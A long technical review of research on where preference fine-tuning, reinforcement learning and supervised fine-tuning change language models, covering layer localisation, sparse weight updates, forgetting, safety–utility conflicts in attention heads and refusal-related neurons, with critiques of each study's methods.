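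Nobody has yet run Luo and colleagues' experiment with preference fine-tuning, but we can roughly compare how far the weights move. Lee and colleagues' short DPO run on toxicity could move a weight by at most about 0.0017 if every update pushed it in the same direction, and by about 0.00004 if the directions were random. For the bilingual model, the figures were 0.006 and 0.0006 when its French began to decay. Models differ in how far their weights can move before abilities decay, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that a short DPO run with a low learning rate mostly suppresses abilities. Preference fine-tuning with many more updates or a much higher learning rate could move the weights far enough to erase them.

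## Where do different training algorithms change a model?

Researchers disagree about how deep in the network preference fine-tuning has its main effect. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) patched activations from a tuned model into its base model and found the effect in the middle layers. SPINAL, a 2026 method that tracks the geometry of activations from layer to layer, places the effect of DPO in the final layers. Part of the disagreement could come from differences in what the two methods measure. The patching study also has problems that make its result hard to rely on.

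### Middle layers or final layers?

Chaudhury used Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, and 80 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly the base model favoured the better answer $y^+$ over the worse one $y^-$:

$$\Delta\log p=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)$$

Chaudhury then replaced one layer's activations in the base model with the tuned model's and recorded how much this margin rose. The effect was concentrated around layer 8, while early and late layers contributed little. Patching from the base model into the tuned one, which is the direction that matters for forgetting, changed the margin very little.

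The tuned model is Meta's official Instruct version, though one of the paper's figures labels it "DPO" and the text describes it as the product of supervised fine-tuning. The comparison therefore covers everything Meta did after pretraining and can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

The pattern across layers is also odd. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream at every token, patching layer 8 creates a hybrid of the tuned model's layers up to that point and the base model's layers after it. Patching the last layer gives almost exactly the tuned model, so it should produce almost the full difference between the two models. If late patches really do little, the tuned model hardly favours the better answers more than the base model does, and the peak in the middle may come from joining mismatched layers. The patches might instead have covered only some of the tokens, but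 the paper doesn't specify this.

Chaudhury's supporting evidence is weak too. Chaudhury used LASSO regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, but it was negative ($-0.18$), so larger distances at that layer went with smaller gains. Distances at neighbouring layers also tend to rise and fall together, and LASSO often picks one of several correlated predictors almost arbitrarily.

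In another test, Chaudhury kept only the four main directions of the tuned activations at layer 9. This produced an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that the preference signal occupies very few dimensions. But four numbers per token can't hold much of a text's content, so the patched model may have had trouble predicting either answer. The share of variance in these four directions is given as about 15% in the paper's text but 98.6% in its table.

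Even a perfect patching study could disagree with SPINAL. If training changed only layer 8, the later layers would still respond to its new output, so the difference between the original and trained models' activations could keep growing until the last layer. A geometric measure would then point to the end of the network, even though restoring layer 8's original weights would undo the whole change. The two studies also used different models and kinds of training, so they aren't yet conflicting evidence about DPO.

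### How many weights change?

Weight comparisons do not show changes concentrated in the middle or at the end of the model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference fine-tuning and counted the weights that stayed the same to within $10^{-5}$.

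Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights did not change. For the DPO stage of Tulu 3, the figure was 81.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter model. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. In the DPO model examined layer by layer, the changed weights were spread evenly across all layers and the matrices within each layer. Only the small rescaling steps between them (layer normalisation) received almost no updates.

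Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training after freezing the weights that had not changed the first time. For DPO, the new model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for the ordinarily trained model. The two models matched on 94.0% of their weights, and on all of them with a looser tolerance of $10^{-4}$. The full match means little unless training had moved many weights by more than $10^{-4}$.

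Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. If each run had changed weights at random, we would expect 36.7% of the weights changed by one run to be changed by the other as well. The actual overlap was about 60.5%.

The team suggests that so few weights change mainly because the model is trained on text it already finds likely. When they ran SFT on a model's own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. In two models trained with DPO on less familiar answers, only about 7% stayed the same. The penalty for drifting from the reference model had almost no effect on how many weights changed. With it, 69.8% stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without it.

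Rounding is a simpler explanation for much of this. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so any update smaller than about 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. A typical DPO learning rate, $5\times10^{-7}$, is more than a hundred times too small to change such a weight. If training keeps the weights only in bfloat16, the weight never moves, however many steps push it the same way. A weight near 0.0001 can move, because the numbers there are much closer together.

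*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Repeating the training in the more precise float32 format gave identical performance, but the updates were no longer sparse. Rounding could also explain part of the overlap between runs, because the same small weights would register changes each time. Since SFT usually has a higher learning rate than DPO, more of its updates would survive rounding.

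*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation instead, in which the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers cancel where the answers share tokens. This may well happen, but there is less sparsity to explain if much of it disappears in float32. Either way, the even spread of the changed weights makes it less likely that DPO changes only a few layers.

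### Six algorithms in three small models

Comparing public models can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data and settings each developer chose. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, therefore ran six algorithms on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used PPO, GRPO, DPO and three relatives of DPO. SimPO and ORPO both drop the reference model, and ORPO also combines SFT on the preferred answers with a penalty based on the odds of the two answers. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

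All the training used versions of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and applied LoRA corrections only to the attention matrices. Sinha and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score each trained model out of ten on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. They also trained linear probes at every layer to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The table gives the probes' accuracy at each model's best layer.

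| Training | Learning rate | Llama-3.2-3B: MT-Bench / probe | Qwen3-4B: MT-Bench / probe | SmolLM3-3B: MT-Bench / probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.33 / 84.4% | 7.35 / 89.0% | 4.84 / 76.6% |
| PPO | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 6.23 / 84.7% | 7.37 / 89.0% | 4.94 / 76.6% |
| GRPO | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 6.36 / 94.6% | 7.35 / 94.8% | 4.69 / 81.8% |
| DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 6.45 / 80.3% | 7.39 / 84.7% | 4.70 / 76.7% |
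| SimPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 6.62 / 84.6% | 7.33 / 89.1% | 4.59 / 76.6% |
| KTO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 6.31 / 95.8% | 7.28 / 97.0% | 4.70 / 92.2% |
| ORPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 2.12 / 78.6% | 5.41 / 85.4% | 4.70 / 76.9% |

Llama's overall score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO training. Scores dropped sharply in every category, including mathematics (8.25 to 2.75) and humanities (5.70 to 1.30), which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a particular ability. But ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, with the same number of answer pairs per update as DPO, so the experiment can't show whether the algorithm or the learning rate caused the damage. The same training did almost no damage to SmolLM, so the outcome also depends on the model.

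Most of the other MT-Bench differences are probably noise. Each score averages 80 turns, so if scores for single turns have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.28. Most of the gaps between the untrained models and those trained with the remaining algorithms are smaller than that.

Sinha and colleagues interpret the probe results as characteristic of each algorithm. KTO and GRPO make preferences easier to read from the activations, PPO and SimPO leave them as they were, and DPO and ORPO make them harder to read in Llama and Qwen. Probe accuracy can change without a matching change in ability. DPO lowered the probe's accuracy by about four points in both Llama and Qwen, but neither model's MT-Bench score fell.

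What the probe detects is also unclear. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) ran preference optimisation through an adapter that could adjust only sparse features. The adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting rather than features for concepts such as honesty. A probe trained to recognise preferred answers might likewise detect style and formatting.

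The differences between algorithms may come partly from the probes' data. According to the appendix, the team took each probe's 10,000 pairs from the "corresponding" UltraFeedback split. KTO has its own version of the dataset, so its high probe accuracy might reflect easier examples. Sinha and colleagues attribute that accuracy to KTO's heavier penalty for bad answers, but they list equal weights for good and bad answers in their settings. The appendix also describes taking activations from the last token of the prompt. That can't be right for these probes, because both answers follow the same prompt and would have identical activations there. The main text's description, in which the activations come from the last token of each answer, is more plausible.

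In Llama, the best layer for the probe was 11 before training, 13 after DPO, 24 after KTO and 25 after ORPO. Probe accuracy usually had two peaks, one before the middle of the network and one after it. A small change in their relative heights can shift the best layer from one peak to the other, even if the information at both places is much the same as before. The 14-layer shift after ORPO therefore doesn't show that the preference information moved that far up.

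### Problems with the feature analysis

Sinha and colleagues then used SAEs and crosscoders to examine the best layers. They trained each SAE on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 98 steps. The learning rate was set to rise over the first 100 steps, so training ended before the rate reached its full value. Researchers usually train SAEs on at least hundreds of millions of tokens.

The feature numbers don't fit the stated dictionary size either. The main text and the appendix both describe a dictionary of 4,096 features, yet the analysis follows feature 15132 in Llama, 10154 in SmolLM and 6910 in Qwen. A table in the appendix lists these numbers and others as high as 15879. The team may have used a larger dictionary than they describe, but then it's unclear which of the other settings apply.

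These three features have the highest average activation in their respective models. Choosing features this way favours general ones over those specific to preferences. The paper reports that ORPO reduced the typical activation of Qwen's feature by 400%. An activation that can't go below zero can fall by at most 100%, so the size of the drop is unclear.

Some comparisons of algorithms also use different layers, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Sinha and colleagues report that activations become harder to reconstruct after training, especially with KTO and ORPO. In Llama, the SAE captured 93.3% of the variance at layer 11 before training, and 70.5% after KTO and 79.8% after ORPO at layers 24 and 25. In Qwen, where they compared KTO with the untrained model at the same layer, the figures were 93.8% and 94.1%.

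The crosscoders have similar trouble. By the end of training, between 94% and 97% of their features had stopped responding to anything. Four of the six crosscoders for Llama also missed the team's own standard, which required them to capture more than 75% of the variance in both models. To sort the features, Sinha and colleagues calculated how much of each feature's total length lies in the tuned model:

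$$\rho_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

A feature that is equally strong in both models has $\rho_j=0.5$. In 17 of the 18 runs, the cut-off for calling a feature specific to the tuned model was also 0.5, so a feature whose direction is only slightly longer in the tuned model would count as specific to it. The exception was ORPO in Llama, where a cut-off of 0.78 makes it easier for features to count as shared. This could partly explain the paper's finding that ORPO left unusually many features shared.

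Besides these problems, crosscoders can produce features that falsely appear specific to one model. The team also acknowledges that it did no ablation or patching, so the results can't establish which components caused ORPO's collapse. The claim that DPO "rotates" features while ORPO weakens them is best treated as a hypothesis. One could test it by restoring the old feature directions and checking whether the MT-Bench score recovers.

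### Why on-policy training forgets less

Where the training answers come from may matter more than which algorithm is used. Training is on-policy if the model learns from answers it has just written, as in PPO and GRPO. SFT is offline because it uses fixed answers from people or other models.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using tasks in mathematics, science questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no penalty for drifting from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and GRPO at the same score on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and a programming test. GRPO improved the new skill with little effect on the old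 ones, while SFT's gains came with substantial losses, especially in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the outputs had moved on the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ the tuned one. A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a much smaller experiment, in which a three-layer network had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. The team then trained this network further on whether digits are odd or even and measured how well it still recognised clothes.

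Here is why on-policy training moves the outputs less. Suppose a model gives three correct answers to a question with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, and wrong answers the other half of the time. Rewarding correct answers mostly rescales what is already there, to 60%, 30% and 10%. An SFT dataset might contain only the third answer, which the model hardly ever gave. For a final distribution $q$ and an original one $p$, the distances are

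$$\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,p)=\log\frac{1}{0.5}\approx0.69,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{SFT}}\,\|\,p)=\log\frac{1}{0.05}\approx3.0.$$

Both models now answer correctly every time, but SFT moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions that real neural networks don't meet, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the closest distribution that gives only correct answers. The proof uses the KL in the direction shown here, while the best predictor in their experiments uses the opposite direction. In the small network, both directions predicted almost equally well (93% and 96%), so the mismatch is probably harmless.

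A further experiment tested whether the distance causes forgetting. In the small network, the team could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team deliberately changed the distance while still using SFT. They couldn't calculate these labels for the language models.

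Measurements inside the small network predicted forgetting less well. Changes in activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation, and changes in weights 34% to 58%, depending on how the team measured them. Old skills sometimes survived large weight changes and were sometimes damaged by small ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know what mechanism inside a model connects a larger shift on the new task to losses elsewhere.

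### Do the original attention heads survive?

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for that link in the attention heads. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer science questions. They then found the heads each model relied on by using differential binary masking with chemistry questions and altered versions of them, such as ones naming a different molecule.

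The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 attention heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had 265 heads and included 52% of the original 297. After reinforcement learning, it had 296 heads and included 68% of the original 297. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better, which might explain why it causes less forgetting.

Circuits this large overlap heavily by chance. If $B$ is the base circuit and $C$ is a random set of heads from the same model, then on average

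$$\frac{|B\cap C|}{|B|}=\frac{|C|}{576}.$$

| Model | Heads in circuit | Original heads expected by chance | Original heads found | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 265 | 46.0% | 52% | 6 points |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 296 | 51.4% | 68% | 17 points |

Overlaps for random sets of these sizes would typically vary by about two points around the expected values, so both overlaps are above chance. But the SFT circuit's overlap is only slightly above chance, and about 5 points of the 16-point difference between the two models come from the reinforcement-learning circuit being larger.

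A random set is also too weak a baseline, because learned masks can differ from run to run even on the same model. If two masks trained on the unchanged base model shared only 70% of their heads, an overlap of 68% would mean that reinforcement learning had changed almost nothing, and some of SFT's apparent losses would be noise too. The paper doesn't report how much two such masks overlap. Another part of its analysis gives different overlaps at the end of training, 59.0% and 72.5%.

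Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model that had already been through SFT, not to the base model. They therefore compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, which doesn't show what reinforcement learning alone would have preserved. If the masks are accurate, the later stage must have brought back some heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, and the team suggests that reinforcement learning can restore old structure.

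A bigger problem for explaining forgetting is that these circuits are for answering chemistry questions, the task the models were being trained on. The older abilities that might be forgotten, such as common-sense reasoning or programming, may depend on other heads. Each circuit also performed at least as well as its full model on the chemistry task, so the set of heads can change without any loss of performance. The paper reports that SFT caused more forgetting of older abilities but doesn't give the scores on the six benchmarks it used to measure this.

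The team's measure of "differential circuit vulnerability" has a related weakness. It calls a head vulnerable if its mask value is lower after SFT than after reinforcement learning by more than a set margin:

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{vuln}}=\{h:\;m_h^{\text{SFT}}<m_h^{\text{RL}}-\delta\}$$

This formula doesn't include the base model, so a head that reinforcement learning newly recruited would count as vulnerable to SFT even if the original circuit never contained it. Comparing both values with the base model's, as the team does elsewhere, gives a better idea of what was lost. By that comparison, SFT removed heads in every layer, and more of them from the middle of the network onwards. Neither kind of training mainly changed the heads that had mattered most to the base model.

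Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that the reinforcement-learning model had forgotten less, although its outputs had moved further from the base model's. Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, which this seems to contradict, uses the distance on the new task, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the benchmarks for older abilities, according to their description of the method. A fair test would measure both distances on the same models, with reinforcement learning and SFT each starting from the base model.

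### What this means for DPO

DPO normally learns from fixed pairs of answers, so it may not share the advantages of on-policy training. The closest evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who used SimPO to train a model on science questions, with correct answers from the SFT data and wrong answers from another model. The model forgot roughly as much as it did with SFT. A simple on-policy method that used only the model's own correct answers performed much like GRPO. Learning from its own answers, rather than from bad examples, therefore protected the model.

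Unlike SimPO, DPO uses a reference model, but any restraint this provides applies only to the answers in the preference pairs. When DPO makes a rejected answer less likely, the loss doesn't determine which other answers gain that probability, so some of it may go to answers the base model rarely gave. Sinha and colleagues' version of SimPO did not lower the MT-Bench scores of Llama and Qwen, but their learning rate was low, so the models may not have changed enough to forget much.

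Developers can bring DPO closer to on-policy training by having the model write both answers in each preference pair itself. Mukherjee and colleagues also count pairs as familiar if the model has just had SFT on the same data. By Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning, such pairs should cause less forgetting than pairs from a different model. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model with DPO, one on each kind of pair, until both satisfy the preferences equally well. They could then compare how well each copy kept its older abilities.

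Even fully on-policy preference training might cause more forgetting than these results suggest, because its reward depends on more than correctness. A reward for correct answers treats all correct solutions alike, so the model can keep its usual style and wording. A reward model trained on human preferences also ranks the correct answers against each other. If it gives much higher scores to a style that the base model rarely used, the outputs have to change a lot, whichever algorithm trains the model.

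## Which attention heads carry the loss when a model is trained to refuse?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it worse at mathematics or general knowledge. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this loss comes from updating a small group of attention heads. They tested this by training different groups of heads separately, which is more direct than comparing finished models. All their training was supervised fine-tuning, combined in some runs with gradient projection, so their results aren't evidence about preference fine-tuning. They show that the choice of heads matters, but their method for identifying the heads that cause the loss is less reliable than the paper suggests.

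### Scoring heads for conflict

The method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), scores every head before training starts. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 500 questions from MMLU. For the weights of head $h$, the team computes the gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ of the loss on refusing the harmful prompts, and the gradient $g_{\text{util}}$ of the loss on answering the questions. A small training step of size $\eta$ towards safer behaviour changes the loss on the questions by about

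$$\Delta L_{\text{util}}\approx-\eta\; g_{\text{util}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, the step helps with both. If they point in opposing directions, it makes the model worse at the questions, which is a gradient conflict. The team measures conflict by the cosine distance:

$$O(h)=\frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},g_{\text{util}})}{2}$$

It is 0 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones.

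A conflict does little harm in a head that the model hardly uses. The team therefore removes each head in turn and records how much this changes accuracy on the questions and the rate of refusals. They convert each change to a percentile rank between 0 and 1, written $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ for accuracy and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$ for refusals. The head's sensitivity and its final conflict score are

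$$S(h)=\exp\big(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}(h)-\tilde H_{\text{safe}}(h)\big),\qquad C(h)=O(h)\,S(h).$$

In this calculation for two invented heads, head A matters a lot for the questions and little for refusals, while head B is the reverse.

| Head | Cosine | $O$ | $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ | $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$ | $S$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | $e^{0.6}\approx1.82$ | 1.28 |
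| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | $e^{-0.6}\approx0.55$ | 0.22 |

Head A scores almost six times as high as head B, mostly because it is more sensitive. Conflict also varies less than sensitivity in the real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the quarter of heads with the strongest gradient conflict has an average $O$ of 0.63, which corresponds to a cosine of only −0.26.

The published sensitivity values don't fit the formula. Ignoring ties, the two ranks have the same average over all heads, so their difference averages zero and the least sensitive quarter of heads should have an average $S$ below 1. That average is about 1.1 in all three models. The averages for the four quarters (roughly 2.4, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.1) almost exactly match the exponential of a single rank between 0 and 1. The team may have ranked the differences again or used only one of the two ranks, and either would change what the score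 means.

The ranks are probably noisy too. Removing one head among hundreds usually changes few of the 500 answers, and each question counts for only 0.2 points of accuracy. Percentile ranks spread even these tiny differences over the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Training a quarter of the heads

Cai and colleagues sorted the heads by conflict score, divided them into four equal groups, and trained one group at a time. They used 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them worded to trick the model. They applied LoRA corrections only to the query matrices, which help determine how much weight a head gives each earlier token. The MLPs stayed frozen, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage training them would do.

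In the table, general ability is the average score on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and two maths tests, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Safety is the share of harmful prompts the model resisted, averaged over three collections.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B: general / safety | Qwen2.5-7B: general / safety | Mistral-7B: general / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
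| None | 66.10 / 67.22 | 76.89 / 57.33 | 35.47 / 50.11 |
| All | 36.78 / 90.61 | 49.91 / 88.67 | 26.07 / 73.03 |
| High-conflict quarter | 56.02 / 91.79 | 54.83 / 77.32 | 19.27 / 70.22 |
| Random quarter | 57.81 / 94.43 | 70.47 / 78.56 | 30.86 / 66.07 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 61.34 / 92.62 | 73.29 / 81.50 | 32.54 / 65.14 |

Training only the low-conflict quarter of heads preserved the most general ability in every model. But much of its advantage over full training comes from training fewer heads. In Llama, training a random quarter kept 21 points more than full training did, and choosing the low-conflict heads added 3.5 more. Training the high-conflict quarter kept less than training a random one, by 1.8 points in Llama, 15.6 in Qwen and 11.6 in Mistral.

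In Llama, training just the low-conflict quarter of heads made the model as safe as full training did. It fell 7 points short in Qwen and 8 in Mistral. In Mistral it was also less safe than training the high-conflict quarter, so some of the ability it preserved there may reflect weaker safety training. A fairer test would train each group of heads until the model reached the same safety score, then compare how much ability was lost.

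Llama reached safety scores between 91 and 95 whichever quarter of its heads was trained, so it could learn to refuse by changing almost any of them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that safety in existing models depends on a small subset of heads. The two findings are compatible, because a model may rely on a few heads for refusal even though training could have used others.

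### Does the damage follow the score?

The results for the two middle groups weaken the claim that a few high-conflict heads cause the loss. In Qwen, general ability was 54.8 after training the highest-scoring quarter of heads, 53.0 and 53.9 after training the middle quarters, and 73.3 after training the lowest. Training any of the top three quarters did about equal damage, but training a random quarter, drawn from all four groups, left general ability at 70.5. The damage seems to depend on which heads change together, which a separate score for each head can't capture.

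Cai and colleagues also trained larger groups of heads in Llama. General ability was 57.8 when they trained all but the low-conflict quarter, 56.0 when they trained all but the high-conflict quarter, and 36.8 when they trained every head. Adding the supposedly safe low-conflict heads therefore lowered the score by 21 points, slightly more than the 19 points lost by adding the supposedly risky high-conflict heads. The team takes this drop as a sign that updating every head triggers the worst conflict, but it could also come from some difference in how they set up full and partial training.

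These results probably come from single runs, although the paper reports averaging three. The maths tests had 500 questions each, so the score from one run is always a multiple of 0.2, while an average of three runs is a multiple of 0.2 only about a third of the time. All eight maths scores from training half or three quarters of Llama's heads are multiples of 0.2, as are all six from full training in the three models.

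The ranking also changes with the questions used to compute it. With 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, training Qwen's high-conflict quarter of heads left general ability at 73.9, less than a point below the result for the low-conflict quarter. With 100 GSM8K questions, Llama's low-conflict quarter became the most damaging of the four to train, leaving general ability at 54.7. Cai and colleagues suggest that removing one head at a time underestimates heads used for reasoning, because other heads can compensate. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the method can label important heads as safe to train.

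The paper's main evidence that the score predicts damage is that the score correlates with the points of general ability lost per point of safety gained. The correlation is 0.95 in Llama, 0.73 in Qwen and 0.95 in Mistral, but each figure comes from four data points, one for each group of heads. If the two quantities were unrelated and normally distributed, four data points would be equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1. Chance alone would therefore give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.73 in 27% of cases, and at least as far as 0.95 in 5%. Agreement across three models makes chance a less likely explanation, but the exact values are unreliable.

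It is also unclear whether the score needs both parts. In Llama, gradient conflict alone had a correlation of 0.96 and sensitivity alone 0.99, both slightly higher than the correlation for their product. In Qwen and Mistral, the product had a higher correlation than either part, but the quarter with the least gradient conflict kept slightly more general ability than the quarter with the lowest product.

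### Lost ability or changed behaviour?

Most of the loss in Qwen was on the maths tests. Training all heads lowered its GSM8K score from 91.0 to 24.2 and its MATH score from 67.4 to 26.8, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.6 to 67.8 and its CommonsenseQA score barely changed.

In the paper's examples, the model's ability to do math looks more suppressed than erased. After full training, the model answered a word problem about frogs with just a number, which was wrong. It also skipped the steps on another problem but got the right answer. Asked how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting, it refused to answer. The model may still be able to do these calculations, but skip the steps or mistake a harmless question for one it should refuse. A simple test would be to give the model the first line of a worked solution and see whether it continues correctly.

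Llama also lost about 13 points on MMLU after full training, so a change in how it writes maths can't explain all of its losses. In Mistral, training the high-conflict quarter lowered MMLU to 27.8 and CommonsenseQA to 25.7, close to the 25% and 20% expected from guessing. Those scores could reflect lost knowledge or a failure to answer with a valid letter.

Training on this kind of data doesn't always cause such large losses. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 40,000 WildJailbreak examples. Harmful answers to WildJailbreak's test prompts fell from 38% to 1% in the smaller model and from 19% to 2% in the larger one. Their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by only 2.5 and 2.0 points. The models and tests differ from Cai and colleagues', so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the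 training settings matter a lot.

### When training on maths weakens refusal

Conversely, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Backfires* that SFT on mathematics can make models more willing to answer harmful requests, which they call reasoning-induced misalignment. They trained eight open models on GSM8K and had GPT-4.1 judge their answers to 300 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average, but it rose by 14 points in Mixtral-8x7B and hardly changed in four of the models. Training on the same texts with a task that required only copying had almost no effect, so the content of the maths questions wasn't the cause.

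The style of reasoning in the training data affected harmful answers more than its length did. Yan and colleagues rewrote worked solutions to include mental shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess. Training on these raised the share of harmful answers by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 for solutions of similar length without the shortcuts.

To look for a shared mechanism, the team compared MLP activations on harmful requests with those on versions reworded to make a refusal more certain. They then zeroed the neurons that were consistently more active on the reworded versions. This raised the share of harmful answers by 13.3 points and lowered maths accuracy by 18.2 points. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered the share of harmful answers by 2.2 points and maths accuracy by 7.3 points.

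Refusal and maths therefore both depend on the selected neurons, but the model's other abilities might too, because neurons that are strongly active on many different prompts may be important for processing text in general. Testing whether an unrelated ability, such as translation, also depends on these neurons would show whether refusal and maths share something specific.

Yan and colleagues also tried to measure the trade-off during training. They calculated how much activations shrank on harmful requests ($\delta^-_{\text{safe}}$) and grew on maths problems ($\delta^+_{\text{math}}$), then combined the two into a score called reciprocal activation shift:

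$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta^-_{\text{safe}}\,\delta^+_{\text{math}}}{\delta^-_{\text{safe}}+\delta^+_{\text{math}}}$$

This harmonic mean is high only if both changes are large. Over eight checkpoints from training on GSM8K, its correlation with the rise in harmful answers was 0.89 in Qwen3-4B, 0.71 in OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, and 0.30 in Phi3.5-Mini. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, since both quantities can rise simply because training continues. In OLMo and Mistral, growth on maths problems alone predicted the rise in harmful answers better than the harmonic mean did. The correlations therefore give little support to the idea that the model trades safety for reasoning within the same neurons.

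Gradient conflict doesn't fully explain this kind of loss either. *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a 2026 paper on harmless fine-tuning data, compared 100 randomly chosen examples with the 100 whose gradients conflicted least. In one model, harmful prompts succeeded 83.0% of the time after training on the random examples and still 54.2% after training on the low-conflict ones.

There is better evidence that reasoning models suppress refusal rather than lose it. Yin and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict refusals and applied it while models reasoned about harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Ablating the 3% of attention heads that most strongly suppressed refusal reduced harmful answers to below 10%. They warn that ablation may harm other abilities.

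*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar result for neurons. Removing neurons associated with reasoning made two reasoning models safer, while removing random neurons didn't. This fits the idea that safety mechanisms were suppressed, but a model that reasons badly may also be less able to write a harmful answer. Counting explicit refusals would help separate the two explanations.

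### Shared neurons under DPO

The closest evidence from preference fine-tuning concerns neurons rather than heads. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to SFT versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed before and after DPO. Patching the DPO activations of the top 20,000 neurons, about 3% to 6% of the total, into the SFT models recovered more than 90% of the DPO models' safety performance. Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect, but most of those neurons had changed less during DPO, so patching them also altered the model less.

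Chen and colleagues then trained separate models with DPO for safety and for helpfulness. About 15,000 of the most-changed neurons were the same in both. Patching these neurons' activations from the helpful Llama model into the safe one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. The reverse patch lowered helpfulness by 3.5 and harm by 12.9. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern. The team concludes that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons.

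This explains a narrower trade-off than the term "alignment tax" suggests. Chen and colleagues measured both safety and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts for testing safety, where a refusal is often safer but less helpful. The patch may therefore mostly switch the model between refusing and complying, without changing what it is able to do. When they used preference data about reasoning instead, the neurons that changed most overlapped much less with the safety neurons. The overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons therefore doesn't explain why training a model to refuse would make it worse at maths.

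## Which layers make tuned models less varied?

After post-training, a model often gives much the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, an effect called mode collapse. In the most direct test of where in the model this happens, returning a block of layers to their pretrained weights made the answers of three models much more varied, with little loss of quality. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost variety those layers account for. It also covers post-training as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

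### Variety within and across prompts

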